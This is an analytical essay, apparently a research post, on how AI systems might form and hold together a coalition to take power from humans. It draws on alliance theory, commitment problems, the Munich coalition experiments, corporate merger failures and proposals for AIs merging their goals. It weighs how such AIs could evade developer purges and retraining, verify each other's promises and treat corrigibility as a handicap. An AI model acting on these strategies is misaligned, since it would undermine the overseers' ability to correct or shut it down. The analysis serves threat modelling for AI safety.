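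Binding agreements would protect a coalition from only some informers. Suppose each recruit brings a 5 per cent risk of exposure, with two percentage points from people who report the first approach and three from members who betray the plot later. A binding commitment removes the risk of later betrayal, which raises the chance of keeping a plot of 20 recruits secret from 36 per cent to 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent. If the whole risk comes from the first approach, binding agreements do not improve the odds. A candidate that can prove it was asked to make a secret commitment can also give the authorities better evidence than its memory of a conversation.

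Purges would remain mostly effective, because a commitment restrains the member who makes it, not the ruler. An AI that cannot betray its partners still cannot help them once its developer has shut it down. Retraining might be even more damaging, since it could leave the AI running but remove whatever made it keep its commitments.

Whether the ruler can outbid the plotters depends on timing. In the guard commander's case, fully reliable plotters can offer him an expected 64. If the ruler first makes his post worth 70, the commander stays loyal, and the plotters would have to promise him more than 87.5 to win him back. Once the commander has bound himself to the plotters, no offer from the ruler can change what he does. The power to commit therefore means that the ruler must make his offer earlier, and he may be too late if he waits for signs of a plot.

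Bidding early is expensive because the ruler does not know whom the plotters will approach. Adding 20 to the value of ten commanders' posts costs 200, while the plotters may need only one of the ten. The commander also has to believe the ruler. If he thinks he has only a 60 per cent chance of receiving the extra 20, staying loyal is worth 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 62, and he joins the plot for 64.

Humans could have the same difficulty with AIs. A developer might promise to reward any AI that reports an approach from a coalition, but the AI would have to believe that the developer would keep the promise after the danger had passed. If AIs could verify each other's commitments but not the developer's, the coalition could win recruits by offering less than the developer.

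## Dividing the gains after victory

A coalition that wins still has to divide what it has won. Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, count 26 coalitions of states that have won wars since 1815. In 12 of them (46 per cent), at least two members later went to war with each other.

The chance of war between any given pair of victors could be much lower than 46 per cent. A coalition of five contains ten pairs, and if each pair had an independent 6 per cent chance of war, the chance of at least one war would be 46 per cent. Former partners may also fight over something unrelated to their victory. Even so, the figure is high for states that had trusted each other enough to fight on the same side.

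Phillips and Wolford explain war between former coalition partners mainly by the commitment problem that arises when one victor is growing stronger than another. They found that such shifts in power made war more likely, but only when the defeated side was not too powerful. A strong defeated enemy can keep the peace among the victors, who may need each other again.

### How a shift in power starts a war

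Suppose two victorious allies must divide a prize worth 100 in each of three years. If they went to war, the winner would take all the remaining prizes, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting. At first each ally has an even chance of winning, but after a year one will be weaker and its chance will fall to 20 per cent.

If the weaker ally fights at once, it can expect 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the first prize of 100. After that, it can count only on the 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 it would expect from fighting for the other two prizes. Peace is therefore worth at most 130 to the weaker ally, so it fights at once.

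Both allies would have preferred to take 150 each. The ally that will become stronger would gladly promise its partner the first 100 and another 50 later. But once it is stronger, it can offer 30 instead of 50, and its partner will do no better by refusing.

This assumes that the stronger ally dictates the later terms. By then it could expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 from a war, so it would give up as much as 50 to avoid one. A weaker ally that expected to get nearly all of that 50 by bargaining would keep the peace. If the weaker ally's chance of winning a later war fell to 10 per cent, however, the stronger ally could expect 170 from that war and would give up at most 30 to avoid it. Peace would then be worth at most 130 to the weaker ally, however well it bargained.

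In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Robert Powell states his condition for such wars more generally. War is certain if one side's expected payoff from fighting rises by more than peace would save. In the example, peace saves 20. The stronger ally's expected payoff from war rises by 10 in the first version, from 140 to 150, and by 30 in the second, so only the second version meets the condition.

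The danger is greater when most of the gains come late. If the first prize were 50 and the other two 125 each, fighting at once would still be worth 140 to the weaker ally. Under peace, the weaker ally would get only 50 now and 60 later, even with a later chance of 20 per cent and the best possible bargaining. A coalition that has just seized power may be in this position, because it might take years to get much out of what it now controls.

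The allies may be able to solve the problem without an enforcer. If the stronger one could borrow a little over 10 and give its partner that sum and the first prize, the partner would have no reason to fight. Powell mentions loans and foreign aid as ways to make larger payments at the start. He acknowledges that the shifts in his theory may seem implausibly large, since a declining state can often slow its decline by spending more on its army.

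### Allies who fell out

In January 1864 Austria and Prussia invaded Denmark together. By the end of October the Danish king had given them the duchies of Schleswig, Holstein and Lauenburg, but the victors had not settled what to do with the land. In August 1865 they agreed at Bad Gastein that Prussia would administer Schleswig and Austria would administer Holstein. Austria sold Prussia its claim to Lauenburg.

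The division favoured Prussia, though it looked equal. Schleswig helped Prussia consolidate its hold on northern Germany, while Holstein was far from Austria and of little use to it. According to Davis in *Victims of Success*, both governments saw the agreement as a way to gain time.

In April 1866 Prussia made an alliance with Italy, which promised to attack Austria if Prussia went to war within three months. Prussia's advantage would therefore soon expire. In June Austria asked the assembly of the German Confederation to decide the future of the duchies. Prussia called this a breach of the Gastein agreement and sent troops into Holstein. It won the war in seven weeks, took both duchies and excluded Austria from German affairs.

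Davis argues that the allies' quarrel over the duchies they had won was really about whether Germany would unite under Prussia or keep its ties to the Austrian empire. This seems right, and it limits what a better contract for the duchies could have achieved. To prevent the war, a contract would have had to settle who would lead Germany, and probably no terms would have satisfied both governments.

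Davis reviews great-power coalitions from 1814 to 1945 and concludes that only the Second World War alliance broke up for the reasons balance-of-power theorists usually give, and even that case fits only partly. But the review leaves out smaller states, some of which did fight over spoils.

Serbia and Bulgaria agreed in March 1912 how they would divide Macedonia, with the Russian tsar to arbitrate over one disputed area. Together with Greece and Montenegro, they then defeated the Ottoman Empire. The great powers created an independent Albania, which denied Serbia the Adriatic coast it had hoped for. Serbia wanted compensation, so it kept land in Macedonia that the treaty had assigned to Bulgaria. At the end of June 1913 Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece, but Romania and the Ottomans joined the war against it and it lost within weeks. The treaty did not provide for the loss of Albania, and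 the tsar could not make the allies accept his arbitration.

### Why the victors of 1815 held together

The coalition that defeated Napoleon came close to breaking up before it had finished dividing Europe. Russia wanted most of Poland and Prussia wanted Saxony. In January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France, which they had just defeated, in case the quarrel led to war. The powers reached a compromise in February, and Napoleon escaped from Elba soon afterwards.

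After beating Napoleon again, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia renewed their alliance and left France largely intact, although Prussia and some smaller states wanted to annex large parts of it. Davis reports two reasons for this restraint. Tsar Alexander thought that Austria and Prussia would be less likely to act independently if France could still be a threat. The British foreign secretary, Castlereagh, expected France to recover whatever the allies did, and doubted that all of them, especially Russia, would help defend a harsh settlement.

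The tsar's reasoning closely matches Phillips and Wolford's finding, since he wanted to preserve the threat that held his allies together. But the four powers also feared revolution and wanted to manage future disputes jointly. They admitted France to their alliance in 1818, and cooperation continued in some form until the Crimean War of the 1850s. The French threat therefore cannot fully explain why the peace lasted so long.

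A common enemy also does not ensure that every partner does its share. In the model in *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos 2026), a coalition deters challengers better when its leading power would gain more from fighting, but its partners then leave more of the work to that power.

### Joining a coalition that will turn on its members

After Lenin died in 1924, seven men on the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, shared power in the Soviet Union. Stalin allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev to stop Trotsky from taking over. He then turned against Zinoviev and Kamenev with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, whom he had also driven out by 1930. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) shows that joining a coalition can be rational even if its members know they will fight each other after winning, though Stalin's partners may simply have misjudged him.

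In their model, three rulers share the benefits of office in proportion to their power, which adds up to 1. Any two can attack the third. Attackers with combined power *a* defeat a defender with power *d* with probability

*a*<sup>α</sup>/(*a*<sup>α</sup> + *d*<sup>α</sup>)

where *α* measures how much an advantage in power matters. When *α* is greater than 1, the stronger of two remaining rulers always gains by attacking the weaker one, so no victorious pair stays at peace.

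Suppose the rulers have powers of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, and *α* is 2. If the two weaker rulers attack the strongest, they have a 74 per cent chance of winning. The weakest then has a 45 per cent chance of beating its former partner, so its chance of ending up with everything is 0.74 × 0.45, or about 0.34. Peace would give it only 0.30, so it joins the attack, although it expects the betrayal and will probably lose the second fight.

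With powers of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45, the same attack has a 60 per cent chance of success, but the weakest ruler would have only a 25 per cent chance of winning the second fight. Joining is worth about 0.15 to it, less than the 0.20 it gets from peace, so it refuses. If the two attackers could bind themselves to share the gains in proportion to their power, joining would be worth 0.60 × 0.20/0.55, or about 0.22, and the coalition would form. Between the more equal rulers, the same agreement would raise the value of joining for the weakest only from 0.34 to 0.35. In these two cases, then, binding agreements matter more when the partners are less equal.

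Chance is essential to this result. In an earlier model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, the larger side always wins. The weaker partner in any attack would be certain to lose the second fight, so it refuses to join, and mutual distrust can keep three rulers at peace. Polborn and Polborn leave out the costs of fighting. With such costs, two victors might leave each other alone, but rulers who expected this would be more willing to join an attack on the third.

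### What allies do when they expect a quarrel

Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) studied the same problem with students in Munich in *Brothers in arms*. Two allies compete against a single player for a prize of 450 tokens. Each player chooses how many tokens to spend, and the allies' chance of winning is their combined share of all tokens spent. In one version, victorious allies split the prize equally. In another, they compete with each other for it under the same rules.

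The second contest makes victory worth less. In theory, each ally would spend 112.5 tokens on it, half of the 225 it would get from an equal split. The allies should therefore spend only 18 tokens between them against the single player, compared with 50 if they know they will share. Allowing for the single player's response, their chance of winning falls from one in three to one in five.

The published paper reports that allies who expected to fight each other put less into their common effort. An earlier draft reported no such drop, so this result is not very secure. Former allies also competed harder against each other than strangers did.

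In a second experiment, Ke, Konrad and Morath (*Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, 2013) let the victors choose between splitting the prize and fighting over it. If both chose to split, they did. If only one chose to fight, there was a 90 per cent chance of a fight. The 282 participants each played 24 rounds of one of four versions, with new partners drawn at random from a small group. In two versions, the allies first had to declare whether they meant to split or fight, but they could change their minds without penalty.

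| Peaceful split | Declaration before the contest | Victorious alliances that fought |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | None | 24.0% |
| 70/30 | None | 54.5% |
| 50/50 | Secret | 27.5% |
| 50/50 | Public | 25.4% |

Even players offered only 30 per cent of the prize should have accepted it, because their share was 135 tokens and a fight should have been worth 112.5. In practice, a fight was worth only about 60, because each fighter spent an average of 165 tokens to win an average of 225. Players offered 30 per cent were nevertheless about 20 percentage points more likely to choose a fight than players offered an equal split. Many evidently preferred giving up money to accepting less than their partner.

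The unequal split also weakened the alliance against its opponent. Each ally spent about 54 tokens when the split was equal and an estimated 17 fewer when it was unequal. Allies won 42 per cent of their contests under the unequal split, compared with 48 per cent under the equal one, though chance could explain that difference.

Public promises did not reduce fighting. Players declared an intention to share 89 per cent of the time, but nearly three quarters of the later choices to fight came from players who had made that declaration. When a player declared an intention to fight, the partner spent about 31 tokens less on the common effort, so partners apparently believed threats. These were one-word declarations between anonymous players who had no reputation to protect, so promises between states or long-standing associates may work better.

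Players were also more likely to choose a fight if they had spent more than their partner on beating the opponent. Each extra token raised the chance by about 0.1 percentage points, so a gap of 50 tokens raised it by about five points. Bulgaria had a similar grievance in 1913 because it had faced the largest Ottoman army. An equal division may therefore cause resentment if the allies contributed unequally.

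*Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (Max Planck Society, 2012) concludes that allies should agree on the division before the conflict begins. This is sensible if something will enforce the agreement. The public declarations in the second experiment also came before the conflict, and they achieved nothing.

### Could AIs settle the division beforehand?

AIs could write a more complete agreement than Serbia and Bulgaria did. They might adjust each member's share to its contribution and specify what happens if part of the prize turns out to be unavailable. If the members trusted the agreement, they would have more reason to work for victory. In the theory behind *Brothers in arms*, the chance of winning is 13 percentage points higher when members will split the prize equally than when they are certain to quarrel over it.

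Keeping the agreement in force would be harder. Suppose two AIs are equally powerful at victory, but one improves faster and is twice as powerful as the other a year later. By Polborn and Polborn's formula, with *α* at 2, the faster AI's chance of winning a war between them rises from 50 per cent to 2²/(2² + 1²), or 80 per cent, the same shift as in the example of the three prizes. An AI that expects to fall behind may therefore attack soon after victory, even if its partner intends to keep the agreement.

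Escrow would not solve this by itself, because the coalition does not yet own the power stations and chip factories it plans to take. A program could instead take control of each asset as the coalition captures it and distribute the output in the agreed shares. But an AI that has become much stronger might build its own factories or seize the program's computers. To stop it, the program would need weapons and the ability to respond to new threats. The members would then have created a third power stronger than either of them, which is close to handing everything to a jointly built successor.

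A less ambitious arrangement would try to prevent the shift in power. The AIs could agree to share every improvement they made to themselves, or give the slower one more of the chip factories. Extra factories would work better than extra money because they would compensate the slower AI at once and help it keep up. Each AI would still have to check that its partner was not secretly improving itself, which could be difficult once each had its own laboratories.

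A partner can also reassure a weaker one by giving up some of its strength. Polborn and Polborn cite work by Fan in which players destroy part of their own power to make an alliance credible. If the larger side always wins, a ruler with power 0.33 could reassure one with 0.30 by destroying 0.03 of its own. The two would then be equal, so neither could be sure of beating the other, and together they would still be stronger than a third ruler with 0.37. An AI could destroy some of its processors, but the reassurance would last only until it could replace them.

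If the defeated humans remained strong enough to threaten the AIs, the AIs would have a reason to stay together, as the victors of 1815 did. Complete victory would remove that reason. But a defeated side that is still strong can also become an ally, as France did for Britain and Austria in January 1815. Humans could offer to support whichever AI expected to fall behind, and that AI would have good reason to accept unless it had already bound itself to refuse.

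The AIs would probably find it easiest to agree before they knew which of them would improve faster, since each might turn out to need the protection. The Munich experiment shows why such an agreement would have to be binding. In the version with the 70/30 split, each ally had an even chance of getting the larger share and learned the result only after victory. This was fair beforehand, but many allies who got the smaller share chose to fight. The AI that improved faster would be like the ally with the larger share, but it would also have a reason to abandon the agreement, because it could then expect to win a fight.

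## Merging instead of agreeing

If the two AIs merged before either pulled ahead, there would be no faster AI to break the agreement. Two firms can avoid hold-up by merging for the same reason, since a single owner has no promise to break. But the managers of the merged firm's divisions may still quarrel over the prices they charge each other if their bonuses depend on those prices. Dynastic unions had a similar limit, because the nobles of each kingdom kept their own aims even after one monarch replaced two.

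AIs might be able to merge without leaving any such aims behind. Wei Dai suggests that two AIs could verifiably adopt the same compromise goal, or build a successor together and give it that goal.

The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai concludes that merged AIs would lose this reason to preserve those laws, because they would not need them to keep the peace with one another. Hanson's argument would hold only if some powerful AIs stayed outside the merger and still needed laws to deal with the merged AIs.

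### A compromise goal

Let *U*₁ and *U*₂ be the two AIs' utility functions. The simplest compromise is to maximize

*wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the first AI's goal counts. Suppose the AIs own some factories and have three plans for them.

| Plan | Value to the first AI | Value to the second AI | Score if *w* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make only what the first AI wants | 10 | 0 | 5 |
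| Make a mixture | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Make only what the second AI wants | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The merged AI chooses the mixture when the weights are equal, and for any other *w* between 0.3 and 0.7. Above 0.7, the first plan scores higher because 10*w* is greater than 7.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group and each of its members rank gambles by expected utility, and the group agrees with its members whenever they are unanimous, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Two AIs that want a successor that is consistent and never rejects a plan they both prefer therefore only have to agree on the weights.

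That could still be difficult because utility has no natural unit. The second AI could multiply all its scores by ten without changing what it prefers. With equal weights, its favourite plan would then score 50 and the mixture 38.5, so the second AI would get everything it wants. The AIs would have to agree on a common scale first, and each would have a reason to exaggerate how much it cares.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) points out that the weights also don't reflect what each party could get by refusing to merge. If the first AI could expect 8 from a fight, it would reject the mixture. The merged AI could instead draw lots, with a one in three chance of the first plan and two in three of the mixture. The first AI would then expect 8 and the second about 4.7. But no weight guarantees exactly this lottery. When *w* is 0.7, the merged AI is indifferent between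 the two plans and would accept any odds, so the parties would have to write the odds into the deal.

Even a fair compromise does not guarantee anyone a share. Suppose that, after a merger with equal weights, a discovery raises the value of the first plan to the first AI from 10 to 20. That plan now scores 10 and the mixture still scores 7, so the successor drops the mixture and the second AI's goal gets nothing. The second AI may have accepted this risk because the discovery could as easily have helped its own goal. An ally who lost out could protest or fight, as Bulgaria did in 1913, but an AI that has handed over everything has no means to fight. Before merging, it could insist on a guaranteed minimum, but this would reduce the total gain that both could expect.

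### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result assumes that everyone has the same beliefs. Critch showed that fixed weights can be a bad deal for parties who do not.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. The robot's camera will make the cake look either red or green. Alice is 90 per cent sure it will look red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but no robot with fixed weights would carry it out.

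Critch proved that an agent acting for both parties can avoid wasting such opportunities only if it does two things. It must judge what each party would gain by that party's own beliefs, and it must shift weight towards whoever predicts its observations better. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two parties gave to what the agent has just seen, the new weight on the first party is

*wp*₁ / (*wp*₁ + (1 − *w*)*p*₂)

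When the robot sees red, the equal weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and halving it scores 20, so the robot gives her all of it.

Critch had in mind two countries or a couple sharing one machine, but the same mathematics applies to two AIs with a joint successor. Weight can move quickly. If three observations in a row each fit Alice's beliefs nine times as well as Bob's, her weight becomes 729 times his. Alice and Bob cannot both be right, and if the camera shows red nine times in ten, the bet that Bob expected to be worth 27 gives him an average of 3. An AI that overrates its own predictions could therefore agree to a merger that soon gives its goals almost no weight.

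Capable AIs might seldom disagree so sharply. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still differ, but if two AIs could share all their evidence, their beliefs would probably move closer together. Each would still have some reason to withhold evidence or misstate its beliefs to get better terms.

### Does a trained network have a goal to average?

Two AIs could easily average their goals if each goal were a formula, but a trained network's goals may be spread through it in a form that nobody can write down. Dai replies that the AIs may not need a formula. If each could find the part of its network that scores outcomes, the merged AI could run both parts and maximize the weighted average of their scores. Dai also argues that if some networks are too entangled for this, other designs with separable goals may be nearly as intelligent and would outcompete them because they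 could merge.

The argument from competition is plausible over a long period but much weaker for the first AIs that could threaten humans. Developers choose designs that perform well for customers, and the ability to merge can help an AI only when there is another AI to merge with.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, an American and a Chinese AI build a successor with a mixture of their values. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, doubts that such a merger would be practical even for superhuman AIs. Gatlen thinks that a model's values are fused with its whole architecture, and gives about a 90 per cent chance that a superhuman AI would need over a year to extract and transplant its values accurately. That number is a guess, but the delay would matter because, while the AIs worked, their human overseers might become suspicious or somebody might build a more capable model.

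The AIs could perhaps merge without first locating their goals inside their own networks. An AI can judge an outcome without knowing which part of itself does the judging, so each could rate thousands of hypothetical outcomes, and they could train a new network on the averaged ratings. But the new network might learn some other goal that happened to earn good ratings during training, a problem human developers also face when they train AIs. Unless the two AIs could solve it, they would be handing their resources to a system that might not share their goals.

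### Handing over to a successor

Joint construction lets each AI check the successor's parts, but this is little help to an AI that cannot understand them. Gatlen argues that a much weaker partner could not tell whether the stronger one was building the successor honestly. The weaker AI would then demand better terms to make up for the risk, perhaps better than the stronger one would accept. Mergers are therefore most practical between AIs of similar ability.

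AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes two kinds of merger. In the first, an American AI escapes to China and joins forces with a Chinese one. To prevent betrayal, they place hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs throughout one company, which the scenario compares to a corporate merger. This makes them depend on each other, but every copy keeps its original goal. In the second, these two AIs and a third design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce a division of outer space. They need nearly a year to produce enough chips that can run only Consensus-1, and the deal could collapse at any time before then. Even afterwards, they are not entirely sure that it has the goals they intended. The story is fiction, so it is not evidence that such mergers would work, but it suggests that a quick and certain merger is hard to imagine.

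Gatlen suggests a lottery as a simpler alternative. Suppose a war would have a 50 per cent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 per cent chance of being won by the stronger and a 10 per cent chance of being won by the weaker. They could instead draw lots, with an 80 per cent chance that the stronger survives and a 20 per cent chance that the weaker does. This doubles each AI's chance of survival without requiring them to average their goals. As with the lotteries for an indivisible prize, the loser must be made to accept the result. A lottery can also be worse for both AIs than a compromise. In the factory example, an even draw between the two extreme plans is worth 5 to each AI, while the mixture is worth 7.

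The winner of the lottery could then fill every post with its own copies. Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that this would remove much of what stops human companies from growing. As a company hires more people with different aims, it spends more on monitoring them and loses more to internal politics. Copies that all served the same person or goal would avoid most of these costs, even if nobody could write their goal down.

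Developers could make merging harder by building corrigible AIs, which let humans shut down or change them and any successors they build. Dai points out that a corrigible AI apparently could not merge with one that is not corrigible, because the merged AI would have to both accept and resist human control. Dai regards this as a disadvantage, since AIs that cannot merge may lose to those that can. It is also a protection for people worried about a coalition against them, because a corrigible AI could not merge into the coalition.

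### How often company mergers fail

Company mergers provide the nearest large body of evidence, because thousands have left records. The most discouraging figure, a failure rate of 70-75%, comes from *We analyzed 40,000 M&A deals over 40 years. Here's why 70-75% fail* (Lev and Gu, 2024). Lev and Gu judged deals from around the world by whether the buyer achieved its aims. According to CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2024), they looked at sales, profit margins, share prices and write-offs, in which a company admits that a business is worth less than it paid.

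Henrik Cronqvist and Désirée-Jessica Pély instead examined how many deals were later undone. Their post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, *M&A Breakups*, covers 1,365 acquisitions that large American companies in the S&P 500 made between 1983 and 2010. Owners later sold or split off the acquired business in 46 per cent of cases, and the researchers judged up to 77 per cent of these breakups to be failures. Their later article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Why Mergers Fail and How to Spot Trouble Early*, compares the sale price of each business with its purchase price, adjusted for inflation or for the stock market. By this test, only 43 to 58 per cent of the breakups failed.

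An older study, *The Success of Acquisitions* (Kaplan and Weisbach, 1990), found a similar pattern in 271 large deals from 1971 to 1982. The share of all deals that were both undone and failures is the share undone multiplied by the share of those that failed.

| Research | Deals undone | Undone deals judged failures | Undone failures among all deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cronqvist and Pély, first account | 46% | Up to 77% | Up to 35% |
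| Cronqvist and Pély, by sale price | 46% | 43–58% | 20–27% |
| Kaplan and Weisbach | 44% | 34–50% | 15–22% |

These proportions are far below Lev and Gu's 70 to 75 per cent but do not contradict it. Lev and Gu count a company that misses its targets and keeps the business as a failure, but it does not appear in the last column. A company that improves a business and sells it at a profit counts as a breakup but not as a failure. Kaplan and Weisbach found that owners received, on average, 192 per cent of what they had paid, or 90 per cent after adjusting for the rise in the stock market. Many sales are also hard to judge. Cronqvist says in University of Miami's *In corporate finance, a 'divorce' is sometimes the best decision* (2020) that buying a company for $500 million and selling it for $200 million is clearly a failure, but that the outcome is harder to judge when the owner sells the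 company years later in a bundle with other assets.

These figures don't measure how the companies would have done apart. Earlier work by Ravenscraft and Scherer comes closer by comparing acquired businesses with similar ones that had not changed hands. The acquired businesses' annual operating income, as a share of their assets, was 3 percentage points lower. That was a substantial loss, since it had averaged 11.5 per cent before the takeovers.

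For a coalition, the most important point about the 46 per cent is that the owner ended these mergers by deciding to sell. An acquired company cannot leave on its own because another company owns it, so these breakups were not broken promises between partners. Mergers bind companies very well, and the evidence is mostly about whether merging made them more successful.

### The same interests but different words

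In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) created small mergers in a laboratory. Each "firm" was a pair of students with the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, one student, the manager, described eight of the pictures, and the other had to pick them out in the right order. The faster they finished, the more both earned.

The pairs invented their own shorthand. One pair began by describing three people, their clothes and the charts on their computers, and after several rounds just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth.

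The researchers then merged two pairs by giving one manager an employee from each. The time jumped to 130 seconds. Both employees slowed down, including the one who already knew the manager's shorthand. The average was 52 seconds just before the merger, 111 over the first five rounds after it, and 61 over the next five. All 11 merged firms did worse at first. Groups that had three members from the start were as fast as pairs, so the extra person did not cause the slowdown.

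The students did not foresee the difficulty. They predicted an average of 69 seconds for the ten rounds after the merger, and the actual average was 86. They also tended to blame each other. Employees who had changed firms rated their old partner 6.7 out of 9 for competence and their new manager only 4.8.

This is evidence about AIs because the work suffered even though everyone in a merged firm gained from speed and nobody had a reason to sabotage it. Hanson similarly objected to Dai that agents with perfectly matching values can still coordinate badly. But the merged firm's problems were mostly temporary, and it did the work of two pairs with three people instead of four. Allowing for that saving, it overtook the original firms in the sixth round.

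### A merger of equals

Daimler-Benz of Germany and Chrysler of the United States announced a "merger of equals" in 1998. Both carmakers were doing well, and their shareholders approved the deal by large majorities. Weber and Camerer report that the share price later fell to about half its post-merger peak, Chrysler began to lose money, and many of its leading managers and engineers left. The Germans were used to a formal style of management and the Americans to a looser one, and they disagreed about pay scales and travel expenses.

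Weber and Camerer consider these differences largely responsible. The American car market was also weakening, so culture was not the only cause. Chrysler's staff had another grievance after DaimlerChrysler's chief executive, Jürgen Schrempp, told the *Financial Times* in 2000 that he had always wanted Chrysler to be a mere division, and had not said so because Chrysler's side would have refused the deal. By then Chrysler had no independent board or shareholders to hold him to the promise of equality. Daimler sold about 80 per cent of Chrysler to an investment firm in 2007.

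The merger therefore moved the commitment problem earlier without solving it. Chrysler had to trust Daimler once, when it gave up its independence, and no later promise could protect it. Two AIs could avoid this only by verifying the successor's goal before the handover. If the stronger AI could secretly set *w* at 0.9 after agreeing to 0.5, the weaker one would be in Chrysler's position.

### Which failures would merged AIs share?

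Company mergers fail for several reasons, and only some of them depend on people keeping their own aims.

| Cause | Example | Would merged AIs have the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | A chief executive earns a bonus for completing a bad deal | Partly, because they could still misjudge each other's worth |
| Poor fit | Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2013 and soon wrote off nearly all of it | Less, if they merged mainly to avoid betrayal |
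| Clashing habits | Students had different names for the same picture | Yes, at least at first |
| Later shocks | Unilever bought the diet brand SlimFast in 2000, and then tastes changed | Yes |
| Rivalry inside the merged firm | German managers came to dominate Chrysler | No, if every part really had the same goal |

Lev and Gu blame much of the overpayment on executives' incentives. Companies often pay their leaders for completing an acquisition whether or not it succeeds, and leaders who make many acquisitions keep their jobs four to five years longer on average. These executives spend other people's money, whereas an AI bargaining over its own goal would bear the loss itself. But honest mistakes also lead to overpayment. When several companies bid for another, the winner is likely to be the one that overestimated its value the most. An AI looking for partners could make the same mistake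 by giving too much weight to one that had exaggerated its abilities.

Poor fit explains less than the number of breakups suggests. In Kaplan and Weisbach's sample, buyers later sold over 58 per cent of the unrelated businesses they had bought, compared with fewer than 16 per cent of the closely related ones. Yet they reported a profit on about the same share of both kinds of sale, 43 and 40 per cent. Companies in unrelated industries may gain little by merging because they have few costs to share, but two AIs with nothing in common could gain a great deal if the alternative was a war between them.

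Cronqvist and Pély regard culture as a bigger cause of breakups than shocks to an industry. They found that culturally similar companies were about three quarters less likely to separate, but they measured culture partly by the ancestry of people living near each company's headquarters, which is a very rough guide to how its managers work. In *Lost in Translation?*, Ahern, Daminelli and Fracassi mention three ways cultural differences can hinder merged employees: mistrust, misunderstanding and mismatched goals. A shared goal would remove the mismatch and most of the mistrust. Misunderstanding would remain, as it did among the students, although AIs might overcome it faster by copying each other's knowledge directly or by replacing one partner's copies with the other's.

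The headline failure rates of company mergers are a poor guide to AIs that truly merged their goals, because a company merger unites the ownership of two businesses but leaves thousands of employees with the careers, loyalties and habits they had before. It is more like copies of two AIs working side by side than a successor with one goal. The laboratory mergers are a better guide, since their members' interests did match. They suggest that merged AIs would go through a period of confusion and then recover. The confusion could still be fatal to a coalition that had to act soon after merging. The AIs could reduce this risk by adopting the same goal but each keeping its own methods. Companies cannot do this because they have no way to give their employees a new goal.

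AIs would be worse off than companies in one respect. A company that regrets a merger can sell the business it bought, but a merged AI would have no reason to undo its merger, even if one of the original AIs had been cheated, because it would judge the merger by the goal it now had. Executives often put off such sales to protect their reputations, and Cronqvist and Pély found that the likelihood of a sale rises from 3.6 to 14 per cent when a new chief executive takes over. A merged AI with no career to protect might abandon a failing project sooner.

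## How many coalitions fail for lack of commitment

Merged goals and unbreakable promises help a coalition only if it would otherwise have failed because a member broke its word or the others feared it would. Their value therefore depends on the commitment share, the fraction of coalition failures that would not have happened if members had been unable to break their promises. Military alliances are a good place to look for this share because governments write their promises down, no court can force them to fight, and wars show whether they keep them.

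### How often allies keep their word

Early studies by Alan Sabrosky and by Randolph Siverson and Joel King found that when a state went to war, its allies joined it only about 25 per cent of the time. But *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) found that states honoured their alliances 74.5 per cent of the time. The main difference is that the earlier researchers asked whether an ally fought, while Leeds and colleagues read the treaties to see whether it had promised to. Many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and some oblige the ally only to stay neutral or to consult.

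Counting only the promises that applied to a war can greatly change the measured reliability of allies. Suppose 100 states have an ally at war and 25 of them join in. Of the other 75, 50 had promised nothing that applied to that war, and 12 had promised only neutrality and stayed neutral. States therefore kept 37 of the 50 relevant promises, so the same behaviour gives a reliability of 74 per cent instead of 25.

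Leeds and colleagues covered alliances only up to the end of the Second World War. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), written for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes how Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended their method to 2003. They found that states honoured only 50 per cent of all alliances and 41 per cent of defence pacts. Storm's figures imply that states kept about 36 of 59 defence commitments up to 1944 (61 per cent), but only six of the 43 that came due afterwards (14 per cent). By this measure, the United States honoured none of its defence commitments in the later period.

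Some of this decline is real, but some comes from how researchers count violations. They count a promise to defend an ally as kept only if the state joins the war itself, so lesser help is a violation. In 1958, when China was shelling islands held by Taiwan, the US Navy escorted supply ships to the islands, and China did not take them. The data still record a broken American promise. They record two more for the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador because the United States had promised to defend both countries, though it could not have fought for one without fighting against the other.

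*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) gives the most recent estimate, which is that states honoured about two thirds of the alliances whose obligations were triggered by war over two centuries, and violated one third. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members. A few closely related cases drive this finding, so it is not strong evidence that governments have become much less trustworthy.

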